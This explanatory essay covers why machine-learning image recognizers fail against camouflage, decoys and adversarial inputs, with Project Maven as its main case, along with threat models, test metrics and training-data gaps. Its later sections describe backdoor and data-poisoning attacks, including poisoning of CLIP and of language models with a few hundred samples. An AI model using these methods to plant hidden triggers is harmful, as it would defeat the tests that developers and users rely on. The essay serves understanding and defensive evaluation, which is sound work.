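# Why machine-learning image recognition fails against deliberate deception, and how to test for it

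## How image recognizers learn and what a test score means

Image recognition is the automatic naming or locating of things in photographs and video. Programs that do this, called image recognizers, can sort the snapshots on a phone or pick out vehicles in drone footage. Most are now neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from written descriptions of each object. Engineers show the network many pictures that people have labeled and adjust it until its answers agree with the labels. Then they score it on other labeled pictures. The score is often very high, but it can fall steeply when somebody deliberately alters the scene, for example by hiding a vehicle or setting out a decoy. This happens because of how the network learns and what the score measures.

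### From pixels to a category

A digital image enters the network as a grid of numbers. A color picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three brightness values for each pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers. The first layer of a typical network takes a small patch of this grid, multiplies each number in it by an adjustable number called a weight, and adds up the products. It applies the same few weights to patches across the whole picture. One set of weights may give a large result wherever a dark area meets a bright one, and another wherever there is a stripe. The network then changes negative results to zero, because without a step like this, any number of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. Each later layer repeats the process on the results of the layer before it, so later layers can respond to combinations of edges and textures, such as a wheel. The last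 layer produces one score for each category.

Suppose that the categories are truck, missile launcher and empty ground, and that their scores are 2, 1 and 0. A standard formula, the softmax, converts each score *s* into e^*s* divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the categories, which gives about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network's answer is "truck", and its confidence is 67%. These percentages only divide 100 points among the listed categories, so even the percentages for a picture of a haystack would add up to 100. The only way to learn whether the network is right about two times in three when its confidence is 67% is to check its answers.

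At the start of training the weights are random, and the answers are worthless. For each labeled image the training program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the right category a small share. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of that share. If the picture above really shows a launcher, the loss is −ln(0.24), or about 1.4; had the launcher's share been 90%, the loss would have been about 0.1. The program then works out, for every weight, how a slight change would affect the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces it:

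new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

It repeats this over the whole collection of images, usually many times.

The training procedure doesn't specify which features define a launcher. It can use any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss. If most of the launchers in the training images stand on concrete, concrete becomes evidence for "launcher", and the weights may depend on it as much as on the missile tubes.

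Learning of this kind takes a lot of pictures. According to Princeton Engineering, present-day deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) combines a network algorithm, powerful hardware and a huge stock of organized training data. Such data was missing for a long time. The main recognition contests of 2005 to 2010 used about 15,000 photographs in 20 categories, according to lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025). ImageNet, a far larger collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began, had a yearly contest with 1,000 categories and more than a million training images. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had the right category among its five best guesses for about 85% of the contest's test images, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. By 2017 the best entry reached almost 98%.

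The ImageNet figures describe classifiers, which assign a whole image to one category. A single frame of drone video may hold a dozen vehicles or none, so military users mostly need a detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels each one. A detector examines many candidate regions and computes category scores for each, much as a classifier does, along with the position and size of a box. It then discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold and removes duplicates. Under one common test rule, a box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

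### Counting the errors

Accuracy is the share of test images that the recognizer gets right. It treats every error alike, which is rarely what the user wants. Someone looking for missile launchers cares about two kinds of error, misses (real launchers that the system doesn't report) and false alarms (reports of launchers that aren't there). Recall is the share of real launchers that the system reports, and precision is the share of its launcher reports that are right.

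Take a classifier that knows only trucks and launchers, and a test of 10,000 images.

| Image shows | Answer "truck" | Answer "launcher" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck (9,900 images) | 9,801 | 99 | 99% |
| Missile launcher (100 images) | 60 | 40 | 40% |

The classifier labels 9,841 of the 10,000 images correctly, so its accuracy is 98.4%. But it finds only 40 of the 100 launchers, so its recall for launchers is 40%. It labels 139 images "launcher", and only 40 of them are launchers, so its precision is 29%. A program that answered "truck" for every image would be more accurate, at 99%.

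Another weakness of the test is that it measures the more useful number, the 40%, much less precisely than the overall accuracy. The 40% is based on only 100 pictures, so the luck of which pictures were included could easily move it by ten percentage points either way. The overall accuracy is based on 10,000 pictures, so luck could move it by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The user of a detector can lower its confidence threshold to let more boxes through, so that the system finds more of the launchers but also raises more false alarms. A published recall figure therefore means little without the precision at the same threshold. Plain accuracy hardly applies to detectors, because nobody can count the places in a picture where the system correctly drew no box.

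### What the score takes for granted

All of these measures are averages over a collected set of test images. They predict how the system will do in use only if future images resemble the test images, with the same kinds of objects, backgrounds, weather and camera angles appearing about as often. Statisticians say that the two sets must come from the same distribution. Developers usually gather one pool of labeled images, train on most of it and keep a random portion for testing. The test images therefore come from the same cameras, places and seasons as the training images, and the score measures how well the system would do on more images like these.

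Precision can fall simply because launchers become rarer. Suppose they become ten times rarer, so that 10,000 images contain only 10 of them, and the classifier in the table is exactly as good as before on images with and without launchers. It now finds 4 launchers and raises about 100 false alarms, so its precision drops from 29% to about 4%.

An adversary makes such changes deliberately. Suppose half of the 100 launchers in the test stood in the open, where the classifier found 38 of 50, and half stood under trees, where it found 2 of 50. The average is the same 40%. A commander who learns or guesses this parks every launcher under trees, and recall falls to 4%. The network hasn't changed and the testers' arithmetic was correct, but the adversary now controls the mix of conditions. The commander can also create conditions that the test didn't include. Camouflage and decoys are meant to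 produce images for which the old score is no guide, so the assumption behind the score fails exactly where the adversary has put in the most effort.

Brittleness is a sharp loss of accuracy outside the conditions of training. A mild loss doesn't qualify, since people also see less well in fog. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) applies the word to the automatic target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s, which was sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Pierson is a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. He considers today's computer vision mature, but warns that models trained on a fixed set of images may quickly go out of date as adversaries modify their equipment and practice deception.

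### Project Maven

The best-known military use of image recognizers began on April 26, 2017, when Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, signed the Department of Defense memorandum *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The team's first task was to help process video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State, using algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts".

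The military had far more video than people to watch it. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one drone produced many terabytes a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock got through only a fraction of it. Work later said that teams could view and catalogue about 15% of the footage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Much of the labor was counting. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017) that analysts spent 80 percent of their time on the mundane tasks of staring at video. The Pentagon also started here out of caution. According to Allen, outside experts had advised it to pick a problem with plenty of data, where lives were not at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster.

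Progress in civilian image recognition made the plan look feasible. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, called the commercial state of the art "stunning" and credited university researchers and heavy investment by industry. He cited no benchmark there, so ImageNet's role in the decision is partly an inference. The inference is reasonable because ImageNet was the main yardstick of that progress, and the magazine Logic counts Maven's technology among the systems built on it.

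A high ImageNet score measures performance only on pictures like ImageNet's, which are mostly photographs that people took from the ground with the subject in view. From a drone, a truck may look like a small rectangle. Shanahan said in C4ISRNET's *The Pentagon’s top AI official explains ‘computer vision’* that he had never seen the military take a commercial capability and apply it immediately. Maven had to obtain tens of thousands of hours of real video from the Middle East, label it and train on it. The footage was on tapes, and Shanahan told Breaking Defense (2019), "We thought it would be easier than it was."

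The team began with 38 classes of objects. Allen reported that people labeled more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets, and that the team hoped to have a million by the end of January 2018. It wanted that many to cover different altitudes, view angles, image resolutions and densities of objects. In effect, it was trying to make the training images resemble whatever the drones would meet. The first algorithms reached analysts in early December 2017, about six months after the project received its funding. Allen reported strong praise from those analysts but gave no error rates. According to Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Cukor pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in live conflicts, arguing that only use in the field would improve them.

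Maven now uses more than drone video. Its detections feed Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that puts many sources of intelligence on one map. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how an Army corps developed the system with video, commercial and military satellite imagery, and algorithms for synthetic aperture radar, which forms pictures from radio echoes. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system handles detections in 2026. The recognizer finds a possible target in a live feed, and a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. A person is supposed to validate the label. The user can then compare the aircraft or other weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result in the same program. The Pentagon chose this recognition task in 2017 because mistakes would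 do little harm, but it is now the first step toward an attack.

Maven has also become a very large operation. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes one Pentagon official on the number of users and another, Cameron Stanley, as saying that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. These figures measure speed and volume, and would look the same whether 95% or 60% of the yellow boxes were right. CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up decisions without losing rigor, but the explainer gives no precision or recall figures to support this. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

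Human review protects against false alarms much better than against missed targets. A false alarm appears on the screen, where an analyst can reject it. A missed launcher has no box around it to draw the analyst's attention, and the system was bought because nobody had time to watch all the footage. Soldiers interviewed by Probasco's team did once notice an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and they worked with the developers to improve it. But they were developing the system through exercises with practice targets, where somebody knows what is there to find, while in a war only the side hiding the launchers has a full list of them.

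## Stating what the adversary wants, knows and can change

A test against deception has to start with a description of the deceiver, which security researchers call a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without one. For example, the claim "this recognizer resists camouflage" is false if a tarpaulin can hide a launcher, but no test can refute it if the makers may then exclude tarpaulins. A test could disprove a more specific claim, such as "this recognizer finds 90% of launchers under any net on this list, when the crew has no access to the software".

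Published attack results need the same care. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models. If an attack works nine times in ten for somebody who can edit the image file, we still know little about how often it would work for somebody who can only paint the physical object.

### Goals

A commander may hide launchers so that the recognizer misses them, or set out decoys to cause false alarms. These goals need separate tests, one with disguised launchers and one with decoys, because a change that improves one result, such as lowering the confidence threshold, can worsen the other.

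The description should also list the wrong answers that would help the adversary. Researchers call an attack untargeted if any error will do, and targeted if it must produce one particular label. A decoy launcher is a targeted attack, because it fails if the system calls it a truck. Hiding a real launcher is untargeted only if any wrong label would protect it, and the label "truck" would not if the other side also bombs trucks. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also lists the goal of making a system useless to everyone who relies on it. An army might do this by causing so many false alarms that analysts stop looking at the boxes.

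### Knowledge

In a white-box attack, as NIST defines it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit images and see the results. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the system works. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule that a cryptographic system should stay secure under that assumption. A defense may still rely on a small secret, such as a key, that its owner can easily replace. The assumption is also practical, because a system that withstands fully informed attackers will also withstand ignorant ones, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

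However, the assumption may be far too pessimistic. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. All six attacks covered by the survey were possible in practice, but researchers often gave the attacker more access than outsiders really have. An enemy army would presumably find it harder still to send pictures to a military recognizer and read the labels.

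Keeping a model secret offers limited protection, however. An attacker can train a substitute network, find a disguise that defeats it, and try the same disguise on the real target. NIST notes that such attacks often carry over, apparently because networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories. An enemy could also recover the whole model from a crashed drone that carries its recognizer on board. An evaluator therefore has reason to run both a white-box test, to see how badly the system could fail, and a black-box test, to estimate what a typical opponent would achieve.

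### Permitted changes

Changing pixels directly takes access to the camera, the data link or the computer, which few opponents will have. An army can much more easily change the surfaces of its own vehicles with paint, nets or printed patterns. It can alter a vehicle's shape with a frame or a cover, as long as the vehicle still works. It can also change how its vehicles behave, by moving them only under cloud or in civilian traffic, and what surrounds them, by parking them under trees or putting decoys nearby. It might also tamper with the developers' training images, which requires quite different access.

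Whoever controls an area can use most of these options. The philosopher David Danks points out in IEEE Spectrum that autonomous machines appeal to armies most in areas that the enemy holds or contests, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers. The enemy also has the most control there over what the cameras film, and has time to prepare.

### Attackers seldom need to be subtle

For years, research on fooling image recognizers concentrated on pixel changes that people can hardly see. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that this work had little to do with security. They counted well over fifty recent papers on defenses that used much the same rules: the attacker is given a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to obey such rules and found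 no convincing example. They proposed five classes of attacker action instead.

| Class | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | Starts from a given image, and nobody may be able to tell the altered version from it | None found |
| Content-preserving change | Starts from a given image, and may alter it visibly if the content survives | A pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter |
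| Non-suspicious input | May make anything that looks genuine to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | May make anything that carries the required content | A spammer whose email must still deliver the advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | May make anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone |

A launcher crew belongs mainly in the content-constrained class, since the launcher must still be able to fire. If analysts look at the pictures, the crew may also want to avoid suspicion. But it has no reason to care whether the picture resembles one of the undisguised launcher, and a decoy has no original to compare it with.

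Many papers had imagined an attacker who misleads self-driving cars by subtly altering a stop sign, which takes effort and expertise and may not work on the road. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes neither and works in any light and from any angle. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the system gets an ordinary image wrong, as any system with a test error above zero sometimes will.

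They also tried some crude tricks on the best-defended recognizer of handwritten digits at the time, which had been hardened against small changes anywhere in the picture. When the experimenters altered the background as much as they liked but left the digit readable, accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Small black-and-white digits are very different from drone video, but the result shows that protection against small changes does not necessarily extend to large changes that wouldn't fool a person.

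Evidence from actual attackers supports this. According to NIST, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) studied web pages built to steal passwords. Among 4,600 pages that a commercial detector had marked as uncertain, they identified 100 designed to evade it. NIST's account of the study says that the makers of these pages used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample excludes pages that fooled the detector completely, because it would not have marked them as uncertain. Swindlers also want quick money, while a government with its own laboratories might find elaborate calculation worth the expense.

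### The case for studying small changes anyway

Carlini and colleagues concede that small pixel changes are a poor match for real threats, but defend research on them partly because its rules are exact. Every laboratory can apply a limit on pixel changes in the same way, whereas someone has to judge whether a picture still shows a launcher. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) similarly argues that defined limits make the results of language-model tests comparable.

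They also argue that a system which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. This is convincing if the realistic attacker can make the small changes too. A crew with paint can't set individual pixels, and its pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the crew may be unable to use a weakness that researchers find by changing the image file. A bad score on a test of small changes is a reason to test further, but it doesn't measure how the system would perform in the field.

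Ian Goodfellow, who helped write both papers, partly disagreed with his coauthors in the one by Gilmer and colleagues, and the paper records his view. His coauthors suggested that a recognizer with more errors overall should be easier to attack. Goodfellow answered that security depends more on whether an attacker can find the errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against other models. Small calculated changes to an image can be dangerous in all three ways, even if such images almost never occur by chance.

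Goodfellow and two colleagues had meant small changes to images as a toy problem, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, that hadn't happened by 2018. They wrote that the best solutions mostly trained networks directly on the toy problem, and that the protection didn't seem to extend to other attacks.

### Average error and worst-case error

Ordinary test scores and tests against an adversary measure different quantities. Let *x* be an image, *y* its correct label and *f*(*x*) the recognizer's answer. Let the loss *L* be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The ordinary test computes

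average error = mean over all test images of *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)

For the other quantity, let *A*(*x*) be the set of all versions of the image that the threat model allows the adversary to produce, including the unchanged one. Then

worst-case error = mean over all test images of the largest *L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*) for any *x*′ in *A*(*x*)

For each image, the tester looks for the permitted change that does the most damage and counts only that one. The list of permitted changes determines what *A*(*x*) contains, so the worst-case error is undefined until someone writes that list.

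Suppose a crew has 200 possible disguises for a launcher, and the system recognizes the launcher under 199 of them. If the crew picks a disguise at random, the system succeeds 99.5% of the time. But the largest loss over the 200 disguises is 1, so the system's worst-case accuracy on this launcher is zero. An attacker who finds the one disguise that works can reuse it, perhaps on every other launcher of the same type. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a Marine Corps thesis on deceiving AI, quotes DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describing such systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

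Random testing is a poor way to find the gap. A tester who tries 20 of the 200 disguises has a 90% chance of missing the one that works. Carlini and colleagues give the more extreme example of a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would almost certainly look like one that never fails. They see this as a reason to search for the worst case even when there is no adversary, because a system that withstands a determined attacker is unlikely to fail by accident.

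If there are 200 possible disguises, the tester can try them all. There are too many possible pixel changes, paint patterns or parking places for that, so the tester has to search and report the worst case found, though the true worst case may be worse. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defenses that looked stronger than they were until other researchers searched harder.

The formula also omits one of the adversary's choices, because it still averages over the test images. The commander who parks every launcher under trees chooses the starting image as well as the change to it. To cover that, the tester would have to take the largest loss over the available places as well as over the changes.

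Whether average or worst-case error matters more depends on how often an adversary is present. If an adversary is present in a share *p* of cases, the overall error is roughly (1 − *p*) × average error + *p* × worst-case error. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which a hardened network was better than an ordinary one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. For detecting missile launchers in wartime, *p* is presumably close to 1, and for counting cars on a peaceful highway, it is close to 0.

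### Three advantages called "asymmetry"

People often call the contest between deceivers and recognizers asymmetric, and they can mean any of three things by it.

The attacker may move second, choosing a disguise to suit a recognizer that developers have already finished and put into use. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any fixed method of deception produces images of a particular kind, so a defender who has samples of them can train on them. A method that adapts to each new version of the recognizer does not give the defender one fixed kind of image to train on.

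The attacker may also need only one change that works, like the single disguise out of 200, so the defender has to show that no permitted change works. This is much harder than showing that a particular change fails.

Finally, the attacker may spend far less than the defender. The war in Ukraine offers an example, though the decoys there are meant to fool radar. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed ones, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). Each decoy carries a Luneburg lens, which gives it a radar signature close to that of an armed drone. Maurin puts the cost of a decoy below $10,000, and that of a Western surface-to-air interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. At $500,000 per interceptor, the defender spends at least 50 times as much as the attacker for every decoy shot down. *Cost Asymmetry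 And Escalation Dynamics* (Dar, 2026) argues that sustained attacks at such ratios can strain a defender's stocks.

These decoys fool radar, so they are no evidence that a cheap dummy would fool an image recognizer. Maurin also has a commercial interest, having founded a company that develops decoys, though he says that the effect of deception on automated classifiers is his proposal and that he has not observed it. The price ratio leaves out the value of protection in case the target is real. According to the press reports he cites, about half of the drones in these attacks were armed, so a defender who held fire to save money would be hit.

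### When the advantage reverses

Cheaper defenses can undo the difference in cost. Maurin prices Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone at $2,500. If a Sting brings down a $10,000 decoy, the attacker has spent four times as much as the defender. This comparison excludes the cost of misses and crews, and the decoy may have cost much less than the $10,000 limit.

The adversary benefits less from moving second if each trick works only once. A new decoy may succeed on first exposure, as Maurin says, but a system trained on confirmed examples will identify a fake of a kind already in its training data. The defender first has to recognize the deception and collect those examples, and how long this takes determines who gains from the race between retraining and new disguises.

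Needing only one gap helps an attacker little if each failure does serious harm. If the crew with the 200 disguises could test them only by driving out and waiting to see whether a missile arrives, and tried them in random order, it would lose about 100 launchers on average before finding the one that works. Even then it couldn't be sure, since the other side might have spotted the launcher and held its fire. Gilmer and colleagues describe a civilian equivalent, a social media site that bans users the first time they upload a forbidden picture. Grosse and colleagues state the general rule that attacks happen only if the benefit exceeds the cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) applies similar reasoning to published "real-world" attacks and finds some that would not have met a plausible attacker's goals even if they worked.

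This calculation changes if the adversary has a copy of the recognizer, or a good substitute. The crew can then fail 199 times on a computer with almost no consequences and take only the last disguise into the field. So what the threat model says the adversary knows also largely determines how serious a failed attempt is for them.

Decoys lose value if the other side can check them easily. *Calibrated Bait* (Gans, 2026) models this for fake passwords that a company plants to catch intruders. The incentives resemble those around a dummy launcher, because the person who acts gains only if the object is real, and the person who planted it gains only if it is fake. In the model, once checking is easy enough, the planter may have to reduce the share of fakes among the objects that the other side is willing to act on. The possibility of a check can hurt the planter even if nobody carries one out.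 If the comparison holds for warfare, a second sensor that quickly tells metal from plywood would make every decoy less useful. But the model is about computer security, and checking an object on a battlefield may take a drone flight rather than a few seconds at a keyboard.

### Tampering with the training images

An adversary can also interfere while the recognizer is being trained. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that if a user pays somebody else to train a network, the supplier can return one that does very well on the user's own test images but misbehaves on inputs the supplier has chosen. The supplier adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen category. Treating the patch as evidence for that category lowers the loss, so the network learns to do it, just as it might learn to treat concrete as evidence for "launcher". Researchers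 call this a backdoor, and an ordinary test doesn't reveal it because the test images lack the patch. To use it, the adversary must later get the patch, or something like it, in front of the camera.

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues judged that academic studies of training-data tampering assumed the attacker controlled an unrealistically large share of the data. More recent work suggests that the number of altered samples may matter more than their share. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) tested tampered captions on CLIP, a widely used type of model that learns to match pictures with text. In attacks on a single image, success leveled off at 35 altered samples, though a noisier training collection required more. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that about 250 tampered documents were enough for both a small language model and one more than 20 times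 larger. For the largest model, they made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Collecting more clean data may therefore not reduce the risk.

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that defenses that work well on convolutional networks do much worse on vision transformers. Convolutional networks apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture, while vision transformers, a newer design, divide the picture into patches and compute how they relate to one another. Many developers build on an encoder, a ready-made network that turns pictures into numbers for other programs to use. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that one compromised encoder passes its backdoor to every task built on it.

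*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists the usual routes for an attacker, including models shared online, outsourced training and pictures collected automatically from the web. An outsider would have struggled to reach Project Maven's first training sets through web pictures, because those sets were made from the military's own video. A developer who starts from a downloaded model gives up part of that protection, even if every picture added afterward is genuine.

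## Checking what the training images cover

Even untampered training images can leave a recognizer open to deception, because they show only some of the objects, views and conditions it will meet. An evaluator with access to the images can find many of these gaps before running any tests. The usual remedy is to collect more images, but how much that helps depends on which images are added.

### Rare categories

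Most large image collections are long-tailed, meaning that a few categories have many pictures and many others have very few. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how this affects accuracy. They searched collections of up to 400 million captioned web pictures for 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animals and household objects, taken from 27 standard tests. They counted a picture only if the concept appeared in both its caption and the output of an image-tagging program. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent relative to the size of the collections.

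They compared these counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models, which can name what is in a picture without further training on the categories in the test. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of training images)

Here *b* is the gain in recognition rate from every tenfold increase in images. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 100,000 is 5, so the predicted rate for an object with 100,000 images is 3*b* higher than for one with 100. Suppose that *b* is 10 percentage points (an invented figure) and that the system recognizes the rarer object 40% of the time. It should then recognize the common one about 70% of the time. Raising the rate by another 10 points would take 900 new images for the rare object and 900,000 for the common one. Adding only 900 images of the common object would raise its rate by about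 0.04 points. New images therefore improve recognition most in the rarest categories, but those objects are also the hardest to photograph, especially when their owners are hiding them.

Frequent concepts might have scored well only because the training collection contained near copies of the test pictures. The researchers checked this by removing the 50 million most similar pictures from a collection of 200 million and testing a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower, but the straight-line pattern remained. The pattern is an average over many concepts, so it can't predict the accuracy for any one of them. An object that looks like nothing else may need fewer images than a truck that must be told apart from nine similar ones.

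Udandarao and colleagues also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points, although the gap was smaller for larger models. Downloading a different web collection would probably not help much, because concepts that were rare in one collection tended to be rare in the others.

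Military vehicles are a rare category in this sense. *Synthetic Data for Target Acquisition* (2024) describes a tank detector with 508 real training images, most of them apparently from the war in Ukraine. Adding artificial pictures, some from a video-game engine and some from a text-to-image program, improved the detector's scores by roughly 10%. But the 1,254 game-engine images had limited variety, since they came from only 25 video clips and showed little fog, rain or smoke. Some of the tanks from the text-to-image program had no main gun.

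### Gaps inside a well-stocked category

ImageNet has more than a thousand training images for a typical category, but people rarely photograph objects in unusual positions, such as a school bus lying on its roof. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, all from ImageNet categories, against a plain background. They first showed 36 ordinary views of each object to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on ImageNet. It named 83% correctly, so the computer graphics don't explain the errors that followed. When they put each object at random positions, distances and angles, the classifier named only 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object.

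That figure exaggerates the effect of rotation because some of the random pictures showed the object far away and therefore small. In another experiment, the researchers started from poses the classifier got right and changed one thing at a time. Tilting the object forward or backward by about 8 degrees was typically enough to cause an error.

More than 99% of the images that caused confident errors also fooled two other classifiers trained on ImageNet, and about 75% fooled a detector trained on a different collection. This suggests that the training photographs in both collections lack some of the same poses, though Alcorn and colleagues point out that the networks may also fail on small changes to poses they have seen.

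To fix this, the researchers retrained a network, AlexNet, with the odd poses included. Its error rate on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. The new images helped the network recognize the bus they showed, for example, but hardly helped it recognize a different bus. AlexNet dates from 2012, and a newer network might learn more from the same images. Still, an army that photographs one captured launcher from every side shouldn't assume it has covered the whole category.

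Barbu, Mayo and colleagues ran a similar test with real photographs in *ObjectNet* (2019). They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph household objects in their own homes. For each picture, instructions on the person's phone specified one of four rooms, one of three camera viewpoints and one of 50 rotations at random, so a chair might end up on its side in a bathroom. They discarded about half the pictures, which left 50,000 in 313 categories.

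ImageNet covers 113 of these categories. On those, six ImageNet-trained classifiers from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's own pictures. People recognized about 95% of the objects in a preliminary check. The room, viewpoint and rotation were recorded for every picture, so the researchers could measure how each affected accuracy. Accuracy differed by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for backgrounds and viewpoints. When they kept only the pictures taken under favorable conditions, accuracy mostly returned to its usual level.

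*Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that clutter may have caused the drop in accuracy, because ImageNet classifiers learn mainly from pictures of single objects, while an ObjectNet picture shows a whole scene. Clutter probably contributed, but it alone would not explain why accuracy depended so much on how the object was turned.

More images helped here too, but the gains shrank quickly. Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of one network on some of the ObjectNet images and tested it on others. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per category, to 45% with 16, and to only 50% with 64.

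### Shortcuts

Pose and background matter so much because a network can learn any cue that separates the labels, such as the concrete under the launchers. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Suppose 95% of the launchers in the training images stand on concrete, and only 5% of the trucks do. A network that used only the ground would label 95% of each correctly, so learning the shape of the missile tubes could correct only the remaining 5%. Its test score would look excellent, but the commander could defeat it by parking the launchers on grass.

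Texture can also be a shortcut. The best-known evidence is an experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). (CNNs are convolutional neural networks.) The researchers began with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 pictures of textures alone, such as elephant skin. They used only pictures that four ImageNet-trained networks had labeled correctly, so that later errors couldn't be due to a poor original.

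A style-transfer program then gave the objects the texture of a different category, producing 1,280 cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Each person saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise that limited further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The networks classified the same pictures. The researchers discarded every answer that matched neither the shape nor the texture. Of the remaining answers, 95.9% of those given by people matched the shape, compared with 17.2% to 42.9% for the networks. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 22.1%.

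A network can do well on ImageNet by relying on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show the outline of most objects. Its five best guesses still included the right category for 70% of ImageNet's test pictures. They then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. When they trained and tested the small-patch network on the repainted pictures, it scored only 10%. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures followed shape in 81% of its cue-conflict answers, compared with 22% when trained on the originals. The network's design was the same, so the preference for texture had come from the training images. The retrained network also performed better on most kinds of distorted images, though not on blurred ones.

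Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The style-transfer program carried over color and some shape along with the texture, and it spread them across both the object and the background, which strengthened the texture cue against the shape cue. The icons people clicked were silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape.

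Researchers removed one visual cue at a time from pictures. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up parts such as wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. A newer training method raised the network's 6-by-6 result to 62%. The researchers conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shapes.

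Both results can be true, because the cue-conflict test measures which cue the network follows when two conflict, while the removal test measures which cue it can do without. An evaluator can use both tests, since a crew might paint its launcher to resemble a different vehicle, which makes cues conflict, or throw a plain cover over it, which removes them. Burgert and colleagues also found that models trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than models trained on everyday photographs. Their reassuring result for everyday photographs may therefore not apply to a drone's recognizer.

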